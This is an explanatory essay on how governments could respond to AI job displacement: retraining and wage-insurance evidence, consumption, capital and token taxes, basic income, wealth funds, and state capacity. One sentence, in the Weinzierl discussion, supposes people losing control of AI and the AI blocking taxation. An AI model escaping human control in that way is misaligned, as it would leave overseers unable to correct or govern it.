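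Evaluations of the retraining disagree. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed workers outside the programme and estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. But the study followed people for only four years, and many participants finished their training during the Great Recession. People who chose to enrol may also have had worse prospects than those who did not.

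Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided the last problem. Some investigators approved many more petitions than others, and cases were assigned to them largely by chance. Hyman could therefore compare workers who got help because their investigator was lenient with similar workers who missed out because theirs was strict. He followed about 300,000 workers. Those who took up the help lost roughly $10,000 in income while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total. In the worst-hit regions, they were also more likely to move to another area and change industry.

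The yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year, probably because some of the skills went out of date. It faded only in states where training was short. Hyman estimates the programme's rate of return at between zero and 9.1 per cent and regards this as a lower bound. His results apply most directly to borderline cases, since any investigator would approve a very strong petition. The results are still better evidence than the 2012 evaluation, because they don't depend on finding a comparison group that matches in every important way.

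According to *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, displaced workers lose more from lower pay in their next job than from time spent unemployed. Retraining doesn't directly replace that lost pay, but wage insurance replaces part of it. Under the US scheme, a worker aged 50 or over who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one could receive half the gap, or $5,000 a year, for up to two years. Payments were capped at $10,000 in total, and workers earning more than $50,000 in their new job could not claim.

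In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) measured the effect of eligibility by comparing workers just above and just below the age limit of 50, using records for 76,500 people at about 1,000 firms. Some other benefits also change at 50, so they subtracted the difference at that age among workers whose petitions had failed. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, and the effect faded to zero after four. Over those four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more, excluding the subsidy, which was about a quarter more than the $68,630 earned by similar workers who just missed the age limit.

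Most of it came from people finding work sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that the subsidy pushed people into worse jobs. The government also recovered more in taxes and saved benefits than it spent on subsidies. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study using Virginia data, suggests that wage insurance and retraining may have similar long-run effects on earnings.

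These are impressive results for a cheap policy, but they come from a small programme. Just over 30,000 people received the subsidy between 2009 and 2021, averaging about $5,600 each. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of people making new unemployment claims were eligible, so employers had no reason to change the wages they offered. If most displaced workers had wage insurance, some employers might offer less and let the government make up part of the difference. Subsidised workers might also take jobs that others would have got. The results are for people who lost their jobs at around 50, and younger workers may respond differently.

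Small rules can also ruin a scheme like this. A Canadian trial offered to cover 75 per cent of the pay cut, but participants had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and few did. In Germany, workers had to apply before starting their new job, and take-up stayed low even after researchers told people about the scheme.

Trade Adjustment Assistance reached few workers, which did political damage too. Leibenluft cites work by Yotam Margalit on the 2004 presidential election, which found that the governing party lost more votes over jobs lost to foreign competition than over other job losses. The effect was larger where officials had rejected more applications for help. Union leaders called the programme "burial insurance" because it offered workers a little money after their jobs had gone, and they put more effort into opposing imports.

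### How far the comparison with AI holds

Average incomes rose in Britain during industrialisation, and probably in the United States during the China shock, but some workers suffered long-lasting losses, and younger people often took the new jobs. Governments offered serious help only under strong pressure, and the help lasted longer when a large group depended on it. Most American workers pay into Social Security and expect a pension from it, so Congress would find it hard to abolish. Trade Adjustment Assistance served a small group whose members changed every year, and it lapsed with little resistance.

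AI could displace people much faster than Chinese imports did. At most 200,000 jobs a year were lost to those imports. If AI displaced 1 per cent of American workers a year, that would be about 1.6 million people, or eight times as many. The comparison is rough because the figure for imports is net of jobs gained elsewhere. Trade Adjustment Assistance spent about $27,000 per participant between 2009 and 2022, so helping all 1.6 million at the same cost would take about $43 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of federal spending. Finding and helping them within months would be harder than funding the help, although governments' payments during the Covid-19 pandemic suggest they can sometimes move faster than in the past.

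The losses from AI would probably also be more widespread. Chinese competition hit factory towns and workers without degrees hardest, while AI affects office work in almost every city. Wider losses might be easier on individual towns, and lawyers and programmers may be better at getting politicians' attention than furniture workers were. But retraining helped people in the worst-hit areas partly by moving them into other industries and places, and AI may leave fewer to move to. Investigators would also struggle to prove that AI caused a particular layoff. Leibenluft therefore favours better support for all displaced workers, with extra help for those AI harms in particular ways.

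British history is a poor guide to how much AI will raise output. Crafts finds that output per worker grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year in the 60 years after 1770, and that steam power had little effect on productivity until after 1830. AI is spreading much faster and may raise output sooner, which would give governments more to share.

The comparison with earlier upheavals is weakest on whether new work will appear for people who lose their jobs. In Allen's account, wages recovered because more capital made workers more productive, and factories and railways needed people to run them. If AI can do both the old jobs and the new ones, more investment could produce more AI without raising the demand for workers. There would then be few jobs to retrain people for. Wage insurance would also help less, because it pays nothing until someone finds a job and stops after two years even if their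 wages never recover.

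## Which policies could spread the gains, and who would pay?

Rich countries get about half of their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, and most of that money comes from wages. Wages also fund much of the consumer spending that governments tax. If advanced AI moves income from workers to the owners of assets, governments could lose revenue just when more people need help.

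Suppose a country has an output of 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners. It taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent, so it collects 24. If workers instead get 40 and owners 60, it collects only 21. Output would have to grow by about 14 per cent to bring revenue back to 24, and by then more people might be claiming benefits. Programmes funded by payroll contributions, such as Social Security, are the most exposed. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* calls this a "displacement time bomb".

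Faster growth would help public finances mainly if public spending grew more slowly than the economy. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate what would happen if AI added half a percentage point a year to US productivity growth for 30 years and everyone's income rose in proportion. Federal debt would reach about 136 per cent of GDP instead of the 175 per cent now projected. Of that 39-point difference, 30 points come from spending growing more slowly than the economy and only 2 from higher revenue. Pensions of people who have already retired, for example, rise with prices, not wages. If Congress kept benefits and services in line with national income, much of the saving would disappear.

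That is the mildest of the four scenarios that Dynan and colleagues consider. In the harshest, AI adds one percentage point to growth, the number of workers falls by 6 per cent, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so they put a high value on policies that would work in several of them.

### How much a tax on wages can raise

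Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask what governments should tax if AI becomes transformative, meaning that AI and robots can do essentially all economically valuable work. They start from a standard production function:

*Y* = *A* × *K*ᵅ × *L*¹⁻ᵅ

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital (including AI systems), *L* is labour and *A* is productivity. In competitive markets, owners of capital receive a fraction α of output and workers receive the rest, 1 − α.

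A tax on wages at rate *t* leads people to work less. How much less depends on the elasticity of labour supply, ε, which is the percentage fall in work when take-home pay per hour falls by 1 per cent. With capital held fixed, output is then proportional to (1 − *t*) raised to the power ε(1 − α). A higher rate takes more from each dollar of wages but leaves fewer dollars to tax. The two effects balance at these values:

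- revenue-maximising rate = 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α))
- maximum revenue as a share of output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

As the capital share approaches one, the second fraction's numerator approaches zero and its denominator approaches one, so the maximum revenue from the tax as a share of output approaches zero. The table calculates this maximum for three capital shares, with ε set at 0.5 for illustration, and the last column follows from the same assumptions.

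| Capital share | Revenue-maximising tax rate | Most the tax can raise, as a share of output | Output lost at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 76.9% | 46.2% | 35.6% |
| 70% | 87.0% | 26.1% | 26.3% |
| 95% | 97.6% | 4.9% | 8.9% |

All taxes in the United States together raise about 25 per cent of GDP. If the capital share were 70 per cent, a wage tax alone could just about raise that much, but only at a rate of 87 per cent and with output a quarter smaller. If the capital share were above about 71 per cent, no wage tax could raise enough. No sensible government would tax wages at close to such rates, so wage taxes would become inadequate well before the capital share reached that level.

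The formula gives revenue relative to the economy, which may be much larger by then. If output tripled while the capital share rose from 40 to 70 per cent, the ceiling on revenue would rise from 46 to 78 per cent of the original output. That would be enough to maintain today's services, but not enough for a government that wanted poorer households to keep pace with the owners of AI.

### Taxing what people spend

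Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. They would tax consumption in the first, when work earns little but people still consume most of what the economy produces. A constant tax on spending is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on the wealth people already have. For instance, a 25 per cent tax on purchases has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages and existing wealth. A household with $60,000 in wages and $40,000 in savings can buy $80,000 of goods under either tax.

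A tax on capital income reduces the reward for saving. Savings of $100 earning 5 per cent a year grow to $432 in 30 years, but to only $243 if the return is taxed at 40 per cent. A consumption tax at a constant rate doesn't reduce this reward, because it takes the same fraction whether the saver spends now or in 30 years. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, replacing a tax on the normal return to capital (the return just sufficient to make an investment worth making) with a consumption tax can make some people better off and nobody worse off. The proof assumes that people's relative earning power stays constant and that everyone can borrow. AI could easily change relative earning power, and many people who have lost their jobs can't borrow.

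Poor households spend nearly everything they earn, so a consumption tax takes a larger share of their income than of rich households' income. Korinek and Lockwood would return the money as an equal payment to everyone. A 25 per cent tax collects $5,000 from a household that buys $20,000 of goods and $50,000 from one that buys $200,000. If each gets back $27,500, the first gains $22,500 and the second loses the same amount. Retired people with large savings would be among those who pay, even though many already paid tax on the wages they saved.

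A consumption tax would need a rate of roughly 37.5 per cent to replace all current US tax revenue. Standard rates of value added tax (VAT), Europe's main consumption tax, run from 17 to 27 per cent in the European Union. Higher rates encourage people to hide sales or to do things for themselves that they would otherwise pay for. The harm grows roughly with the square of the rate, so a 40 per cent tax does about four times as much harm as a 20 per cent one. When a consumption tax reaches its practical limit, Korinek and Lockwood accept a tax on capital income as a second-best way to redistribute.

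They would also tax economic rents, which are returns above what was needed to attract an investment. Land and radio spectrum earn rents, and dominant AI companies may too. In theory, a tax on rents doesn't discourage investment, but tax officials have trouble identifying rents. For example, if ten start-ups each raise $100 million, nine fail and one ends up worth $1.1 billion, the survivor's investors seem to have made a huge excess return, but the return across all ten companies is 10 per cent.

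### Taxing capital that AI owns

In the second, more speculative stage, either AI systems control nearly all capital or a few people who already have everything they want own it, and most of the output goes back into more AI. A consumption tax then misses most of the economy, so the government has to tax the capital itself. If it taxes too much now, less capital will be left to grow, and there will be less to tax later.

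In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to wellbeing next year compared with this year. Economists often put β at about 0.96, which gives a rate of about 4 per cent. The tax applies to the capital as well as its earnings, so it resembles a wealth tax more than a tax on profits.

The result depends heavily on how willing people are to postpone consumption. If they are less willing and AI capital grows fast, Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11 per cent. If $100 of AI capital grows to $120 over a year, a 4 per cent tax takes $4.80 and leaves $115.20 to grow, while an 11 per cent tax takes $13.20 and leaves $106.80. If growth continued at this pace, the lower rate would bring in more money each year from the fifteenth year on, but a household that has just lost its income needs help sooner.

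In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a comment on their paper, Weinzierl (2025) doubts that taxation would mean much if people had lost control of AI, since it isn't clear why the AI would allow it. If people were still in control, he sees less difficulty than Korinek and Lockwood do. Output would be so abundant that discouraging some investment would hardly matter, and most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and company profits. Weinzierl argues that these taxes help people see the economic system as legitimate, a benefit missing from the standard theory. He doesn't estimate this benefit, but it could be large when a small group is becoming extremely rich.

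Weinzierl also expects a large basic income to do little for people whose careers have disappeared. He prefers steeply negative tax rates, where the government adds to what people earn, and perhaps pay for meaningful work that has little market value today. Korinek and Lockwood argue that such proposals, which tie payments to work, make sense only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to take a job, such as structure in their day, or benefits to others, such as political stability. Otherwise, they argue, people are better off getting the money and choosing for themselves whether to work. Neither side has tested this in an economy where not working is normal.

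### Sharing ownership

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, separate AI software from physical capital, which in their model includes chips and robots as well as ordinary machines. Production needs physical capital and cognitive work together, just as a delivery firm needs both lorries and drivers. People or AI can do the cognitive work. They consider three main scenarios:

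- AI remains a tool. It needs people to direct it, so human work stays scarce and keeps a stable share of income.
- AI automates some essential tasks completely. People move into the remaining tasks, where their work is scarce and well paid. Inequality may rise for a long time before it falls back.
- AI becomes transformative and can do every essential task. The labour share tends to zero, and the share going to physical capital tends to 100 per cent.

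In the model, scarcer inputs earn a larger share of income. Once AI can do all the thinking, software is plentiful, while chips and robots are scarce. In a simple version of the formula, AI and physical capital each earn half of all income when there are equal amounts of both. AI's share falls to 10 per cent when there is nine times as much AI work as physical capital, and to 1 per cent when there is 99 times as much.

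This is why Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to fade in importance. A token tax is a charge on the units of text or data that an AI model processes, so it falls on the abundant input. In the short run it could reduce inequality more than a general capital tax, because AI ownership is concentrated. In the long run there would be little income left for it to tax. But the argument depends on AI work continuing to grow faster than the hardware. Growiec and colleagues also assume that the two eventually grow at the same rate, in which case AI's share in the simple version above would level off instead of vanishing.

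They favour policies that spread the income from physical capital. Capital is distributed far more unequally than earnings. On the Gini scale, 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything. For the United States, they cite figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

Universal basic capital would give every citizen a share in productive assets. Growiec and colleagues would ban trading in these shares, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. Universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, without a means test or a work requirement. A basic income funded by a tax on capital income could produce the same incomes as basic capital. For example, citizens would split the same sum equally whether a fund owned a third of all capital or the government taxed capital income at one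 third.

Payments from basic capital would probably grow faster than a basic income. If capital income grew by 6 per cent a year, a share in it that first paid $10,000 would pay about $32,000 after 20 years. A basic income that rose only with prices would still be worth $10,000. Growiec and colleagues make a prediction, which they call speculative, that owners would lobby to keep a basic income growing slowly and would try to hide or move their capital. This would give basic capital an advantage.

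Broadening ownership still requires someone to give up assets. One proposal would make large firms give a public fund some of their shares, in proportion to their domestic sales so that moving abroad wouldn't reduce what they owe. Existing shareholders would lose about as much as they would under a permanent tax on their returns. Korinek and Lockwood also favor broad ownership, but they warn that a sudden levy on wealth looks like expropriation. After one levy, investors may expect more.

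### The disagreement over taxing capital

Korinek and Lockwood agree with Growiec and colleagues that governments would have to tax capital if AI systems used most of what the economy produced. They disagree about the earlier period, when people still consume most output. Korinek and Lockwood would rely on consumption taxes and tax the normal return to capital only as a fallback. Growiec and colleagues accept that consumption taxes would reduce inequality but expect taxes aimed at capital to reduce it more, because consumption taxes also fall on people who live on wages.

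Much of this comes from differences in what the papers measure. Korinek and Lockwood count the future income that people lose when a tax discourages saving. Growiec and colleagues measure only inequality and don't model how people decide how much to save. Their measure would not change if a tax made everyone 10 per cent poorer. Their ranking is therefore a guide to which policies narrow the gap, but not to which would leave the median household with the most money.

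However, the owners of AI pay a consumption tax only when they spend. An investor who makes $1 billion in a year and buys $10 million of goods would pay $2.5 million under a 25 per cent consumption tax, but $200 million under a 20 per cent tax on capital income. Korinek and Lockwood could reply that she or her heirs will pay the rest of the tax when they spend the money. If they never spend it, the economy is already moving into the second stage, in which Korinek and Lockwood would tax capital too.

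The dispute therefore depends largely on how much of AI's profits the owners will ever spend. Korinek and Lockwood have the better case if ownership is spread across pension funds and millions of households, while Growiec and colleagues do if a few founders and investors hold most of the shares. A government that can't tell how concentrated ownership will be could tax rents more heavily and start building up public shareholdings, since both papers support spreading ownership.

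### Taxes on tokens, compute and robots

Proposed "AI taxes" differ in what they tax. A compute tax applies to chips or data centres, and a robot tax applies to machines. Both tax capital, so Korinek and Lockwood would not rely on them until the second stage. They would tax tokens earlier, but only when the buyer is a final consumer.

They exempt business use because a tax on inputs distorts how firms produce. If a hospital pays a token tax, it may go back to a slower way of reading scans even though AI would be cheaper for society. Under a VAT, the hospital's suppliers could reclaim the tax on their own purchases, so the tax would fall only on the final sale. European consumers already pay VAT on their chatbot subscriptions. A token tax limited to final consumers would therefore raise little beyond what a good VAT collects, except perhaps on free services, which have no price to tax.

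A tax on business use may still be worth having because it could discourage firms from replacing workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want a tax on automated tasks because firms that lay off workers ignore the sales other firms lose as a result. Korinek and Lockwood leave this kind of corrective tax out of their main analysis, but they discuss work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which taxing technologies that replace workers steers inventors towards technologies that help workers. Such a tax works best while human labour is still valuable. The more automation it prevents, the less there is to tax, so a government shouldn't count on it for revenue.

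Two other ideas target the physical resources that limit AI. Thomas Larsen and colleagues propose capping the production of robots and compute, auctioning permits and paying the proceeds to citizens. Growiec and colleagues treat this as a capital tax combined with a basic income, but say the tax is harder to evade because companies pay before they build. Taxes on land and energy are also hard to avoid, since companies can't hide a data centre's electricity use, but they would not raise enough on their own. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income, so even a tax that took all of those earnings would raise less than a fifth of current US tax revenue.

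### Insurance for people who lose their jobs

In an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho compare ways a government could distribute money, leaving aside how to raise it. Separating the two questions is useful because almost any of the taxes above could pay for almost any of the schemes below. The schemes differ in who gets help, how soon, and what happens if forecasts about AI are wrong.

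Transition insurance is for people who lose their jobs but will probably find new ones. Litan proposes it as protection against AI's disruption of the job market in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by the Brookings Institution. *Resilient by Design* contains a two-tier version. The first tier, AI Adjustment Insurance, extends unemployment benefits and adds retraining and wage insurance, which did well in US trials among older workers. The second is an income guarantee that would apply if joblessness became widespread and lasting.

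The cost of supporting workers who lose their jobs to AI depends mostly on how soon they find new ones. If 1 per cent of US workers, or 1.6 million people, lost their jobs this way each year and each received $20,000 for one year, the bill would be $32 billion a year. If none of them ever found work and the payments continued, 16 million people would be receiving support after ten years, at $320 billion a year. An insurance scheme would normally stop paying people before then, which would keep it affordable but leave many of them with no income.

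Others would improve existing benefits. Matt Bruenig, who founded the People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank, has long argued for a larger welfare state with universal benefits. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for strengthening existing programmes over creating special ones for AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. With this approach, officials don't have to prove that AI caused a layoff, and they can use the staff, rules and payment systems they already have.

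*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, so that the safety net also rebuilds workers' bargaining power, which the other schemes do not address. But in the United States, this would make unions responsible for a national service after decades of decline. It would also draw the dispute over unions into the debate about benefits.

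Even generous unemployment insurance has limits. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (Monroe, 2026) argues that sweeping job losses would require other policies as well. Unemployment insurance also misses young people who can't find a first job, because someone who has never worked usually can't claim it.

### Payments to everyone on a low income

A negative income tax would cover those people. The government sets a guaranteed income and reduces the payment as earnings rise. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a reduction of 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000 and has $17,000 in total. Payments stop once earnings reach $24,000. A basic income of $12,000 combined with a 50 per cent tax on the first $24,000 of earnings would leave everyone in that range with the same income, but it would move much more money through the tax system.

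Google DeepMind, which develops AI, has published two evaluations of policies that could spread the gains, both titled *Economic Policy for AGI* (artificial general intelligence). In one, Jacobs and Imas (2026), economists at the company, judge eleven policies by their effects on people's welfare and democratic power, their feasibility, and how well they would hold up in different futures. The other, a research paper, uses an automated multi-agent method to score 24 policies. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by industrial policy.

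The scores organise judgements and are not evidence of what the policies would do. The company also has an interest in the answer, since it would prefer some ways of funding a negative income tax to others. The recommendation is still reasonable, because a negative income tax expands automatically as AI displaces more people, so it costs little extra if few are displaced. Each additional million adults with no income would add $12 billion a year to the cost.

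The main weakness of a guaranteed income is that it protects people from poverty without protecting their standard of living. A programmer who goes from a $90,000 salary to a $12,000 guarantee loses 87 per cent of her income. Insurance linked to past earnings would help her more at first. There is a strong case for combining the two, with insurance for the first year or two and a guarantee for as long as someone needs it.

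A full basic income costs far more up front. Paying $12,000 a year to about 270 million American adults would cost $3.24 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP. To raise that, the government would need a consumption tax of about 15 per cent on top of existing taxes, based on Korinek and Lockwood's figure for consumption. Many households would pay about as much in extra tax as they received, so the net cost to taxpayers would be much smaller. But voters would have to accept the whole tax rise before they knew whether AI would make it necessary.

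Trials of basic income have generally found that it improves wellbeing and financial security and has only a small effect on how much people work, according to Growiec and colleagues. These results are encouraging but limited, because people in a temporary trial know they will need a job later, and the rest of the country doesn't pay higher taxes to fund it. If AI makes jobs permanently scarce, discouraging work becomes less of a concern, as *Resilient by Design* points out.

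### Funds that own part of the AI economy

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns. It could buy shares in AI companies, or in the whole stock market, and pay citizens a dividend. Korinek and Lockwood value such funds as insurance because the returns should rise if AI takes over much of the economy's work, just as revenue from wage taxes falls. If AI stalls, the returns are modest, but people also need less help.

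The insurance is only partial, because the fund pays market prices. If investors already expect an AI boom, the fund makes unusual gains only when AI does better than they expect. If the boom collapses, taxpayers bear the loss. Companies could also promise to share exceptional profits, known as a windfall clause, but a voluntary promise gives the public a weaker claim than stock it owns.

Building a large fund takes decades. To pay every American adult $1,000 a year while withdrawing 4 per cent of its assets annually, a fund would need $6.75 trillion. If the government put in $100 billion a year and earned 5 per cent, the fund would take about 30 years to reach that size. Even at 15 per cent, it would take 17 years. A wealth fund therefore can't help people who lose their jobs in the next few years, but the long delay is also a reason to begin early.

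The table compares the schemes using the same illustrative payments as above.

| Policy | Illustrative US cost | Speed | Main weakness if forecasts are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better existing benefits | $20 billion a year per million recipients | Months, where payment systems work | Misses people who have never had a job and those whose claims run out |
| Transition insurance | $20 billion a year per million recipients | A year or more to set up | Assumes that most people find new work |
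| Negative income tax | $12 billion a year per million adults with no income | A year or more to set up | Replaces little of a middle-class salary |
| Basic income | $3.24 trillion a year before extra taxes | Quick to pay once funded | Very expensive if AI displaces few people |
| Wealth fund | $6.75 trillion in assets for $1,000 per adult a year | Decades | Loses money if AI disappoints investors |

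No single scheme does well on every criterion. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests starting with expanded unemployment insurance, then adding new taxes, basic income, wealth funds or shared equity if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. Anthropic is less certain about the later steps. It would also have to pay some of the new taxes itself. Acting in sequence avoids spending trillions on a problem that may not arrive, but it fails if the legislature waits for mass unemployment before working on the later steps, since a new tax or fund can take years to prepare.

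### What governments have already enacted

Most of the policies governments had adopted by late 2026 were conventional. Nearly all rich countries have unemployment insurance and cash benefits. More than 170 countries have a VAT, though the United States has no national one. Norway and Alaska built large public funds from oil revenue, and Alaska's fund pays residents a yearly dividend.

The newer ideas have mostly been adopted only in part. Growiec and colleagues write that no country has permanently adopted a universal basic income. The Marshall Islands comes closest. In late 2025, it began paying resident citizens about $200 every three months from a trust fund. No country has a full negative income tax either. The US Earned Income Tax Credit, which dates from 1975, resembles the wage top-ups that Weinzierl prefers, but it pays nothing to people with no earnings, so it would not help workers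 whom AI left without a job.

Transition insurance for AI remains a proposal. Growiec and colleagues discuss token, compute and robot taxes only as proposals and name no country that has adopted one. South Korea's 2017 decision to reduce a tax break for automation is sometimes called the first robot tax, but it imposed no new tax.

The United States has made a small start on universal basic capital. Under a law passed in 2025, the federal government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born a US citizen from 2025 to 2028. If the money grows by 5 per cent a year after inflation, each child will have about $2,400 at 18.

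## Do governments have the capacity to carry such policies out?

Governments in rich countries can send money to almost everyone within weeks, and they collect taxes on wages reliably. They struggle when a policy requires them to judge an AI system they didn't build, tax income that only the recipient knows about, or check why somebody lost a job. The most detailed evidence comes from the United States, because auditors looked closely at how it paid people during the Covid-19 pandemic.

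### Information about models and jobs

Officials rely mostly on the companies that build the leading AI models to learn what those models can do. Outside researchers can test a model once it is on sale, but the company decides what to reveal about its training and its own safety tests. Xavier points out that responsibility is also hard to trace, because one firm develops a model, another builds a product on it and a third uses the product. Companies' voluntary safety frameworks differ in what they cover and in whether anyone can enforce them. The framework that the US government set up in 2026 for early access to the most advanced models is also voluntary.

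Data on actual harm is also limited. The OECD tracks AI incidents through news reports, which can give early warning of a problem but partly reflect what journalists find interesting.

Governments know more about jobs. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022), a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains that employers generally must report each worker's earnings to a state agency every quarter. These records show that someone's pay has stopped, but most don't include occupation, and none shows whether AI was the reason. Researchers have therefore relied heavily on data from ADP and Anthropic, and either company could stop sharing its data.

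Since 2025, New York State has asked firms giving advance notice of mass layoffs whether AI or automation contributed. The question is easy to ask, but firms that answer yes risk bad publicity, and officials can't easily disprove a false denial. Officials would probably learn more if firms added job titles to their quarterly reports on workers' earnings, because they could see which occupations were shrinking without asking anyone to explain a particular layoff.

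### People who can test the models

The US body that tests advanced models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to a budget presentation by NIST (2026), CAISI has $11.0 million a year, and the administration has asked Congress for $28.0 million for 2027. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so CAISI might have more money but fewer NIST experts to call on.

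Even the larger sum looks too small for the work. IFP, a think tank that campaigns for more science funding, puts CAISI's current operating budget at $15 million and estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the administration's AI plan. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The White House office that advises the president on science and technology gets $8.0 million, and the House Science Committee (2026) lists no increase in the request for 2027.

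Britain spends more on testing. In 2025 its AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year (roughly $88 million) and more than 100 technical staff. The European Union's AI Office had more than 125 staff, though many of them promote AI instead of supervising it. The AI Office has stronger legal powers than CAISI or the British institute, which depend mainly on companies' agreement. The EU's AI Act lets the office demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, and seek fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

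All three compete for staff with companies that spend billions of dollars a year on AI research. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000, and the British institute has advertised research posts at up to £145,000. Leading AI companies have offered sought-after researchers millions, much of it in shares. Some people will accept less money for public service, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) lists slow recruitment, security clearances and poor career prospects as obstacles.

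Brookings also found that just under 3 per cent of the more than 56,000 technical posts the federal government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills. The number of such posts rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, when the Biden administration was trying to recruit hundreds of specialists. From the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Many recently hired specialists were still on probation when the Trump administration began cutting staff, which made them easy to dismiss. Brookings could not establish how many left.

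Money is the easier problem to fix, since $84 million is about the price of one F-35A fighter jet, as IFP notes. But a better-funded CAISI would not necessarily help people who lose work. In a March presentation, NIST listed its focus areas as spreading the use of American AI, tracking competition with China, and security, none of which concerns jobs or household income.

### Collecting the tax

Tax offices collect more of the tax owed when someone other than the taxpayer reports the income. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates that people fail to report about 1 per cent of wages, because employers report them and withhold the tax. The figure is about 6 per cent for income such as dividends, which banks and brokers report, usually without withholding tax. It is 55 per cent for income that others rarely report, such as a sole trader's profits.

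AI could therefore make tax harder to collect even if total income grows. Suppose the owner of a small business replaces an employee earning $50,000 with AI and keeps the salary as profit. At the average rates, about $500 of the wage would have gone unreported, compared with $27,500 of the profit. The gap would be much smaller for large companies, because they have audited accounts and their shareholders' brokers report to the IRS. So hidden income is a bigger risk if AI helps many people to work for themselves than if a few listed companies earn most of the profits.

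The newer taxes would need different skills. A tax on capital itself requires officials to value assets every year, including shares in private companies that nobody is selling. A VAT is easier to enforce, because businesses need their suppliers' invoices to reclaim tax, but the United States has no national VAT and would have to build the system to collect one. Australia, a much smaller country, began collecting its version in July 2000, about a year after passing the law.

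The IRS also has fewer people for such work, having lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025. Software can make up for some of this by picking out suspicious returns, but someone still has to act on them. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field test in which a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department then followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for handling the model's warnings.

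### A claim for unemployment benefit in 2020

US unemployment insurance is the system that would have to help many of the people displaced by AI. Congress sets the broad rules, and the states run their own programmes. In normal times a claim goes through these steps:

1. The worker applies to the state agency, usually online, and lists recent employers.
2. The agency checks whether the worker earned enough to qualify, using employers' quarterly reports.
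3. It asks the last employer why the job ended, since people who quit without good reason or lose a job through misconduct usually don't qualify.
4. If something looks wrong, the worker has a right to hear about it and respond before the agency refuses the claim.
5. The agency pays, and the worker keeps confirming that he or she is available for work and looking for it.

Under the federal standard, 87 per cent of first payments should arrive within 14 or 21 days, depending on the state. In January 2020 about 7 per cent of recipients waited more than three weeks, according to NECN.

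Then the pandemic closed much of the economy. Florida received 73,344 ordinary claims between March and May 2019 and 1.88 million in the same months of 2020, nearly 26 times as many. The agencies had been shrinking. Federal funding for running the system depends partly on the number of claims, so it had dropped from $3.2 billion in 2010 to $2.5 billion in 2019 as unemployment fell. Many states also used computer systems from the 1970s.

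On March 27, 2020, Congress added three temporary unemployment programmes. One paid an extra $600 a week, another extended benefits for people who had used them up, and the third, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, covered the self-employed and others who had never qualified. This last programme was the hardest to run, because the states had no earnings reports for many of these workers. Some states had to build a separate computer system for it.

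States could not solve the problem quickly by hiring. Arizona normally trained the staff who decide disputed claims for six to eight weeks, and could cut this only to five. Florida increased its staff by 93 per cent and still could not keep up. Minnesota officials calculated that they would need about 4,000 people, which they considered impractical. Callers in Florida and Wyoming sometimes waited eight hours or more to speak to someone, and GAO reports that one person in Wyoming who couldn't get through "just let it go".

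From April 2020 to September 2021, six states examined by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General made 70 per cent of first payments within 21 days. Across the country, at least 6.2 million people waited a month or more for pandemic benefits, according to the Office's *COVID-19* (2022). *Building Resilience* (2025), a plan for reforming the system, reports that states paid 69.1 per cent of first payments on time in the 2023 financial year, up from 61.2 per cent a year earlier. The plan treats this as notable progress, but the rate was still far below the standard.

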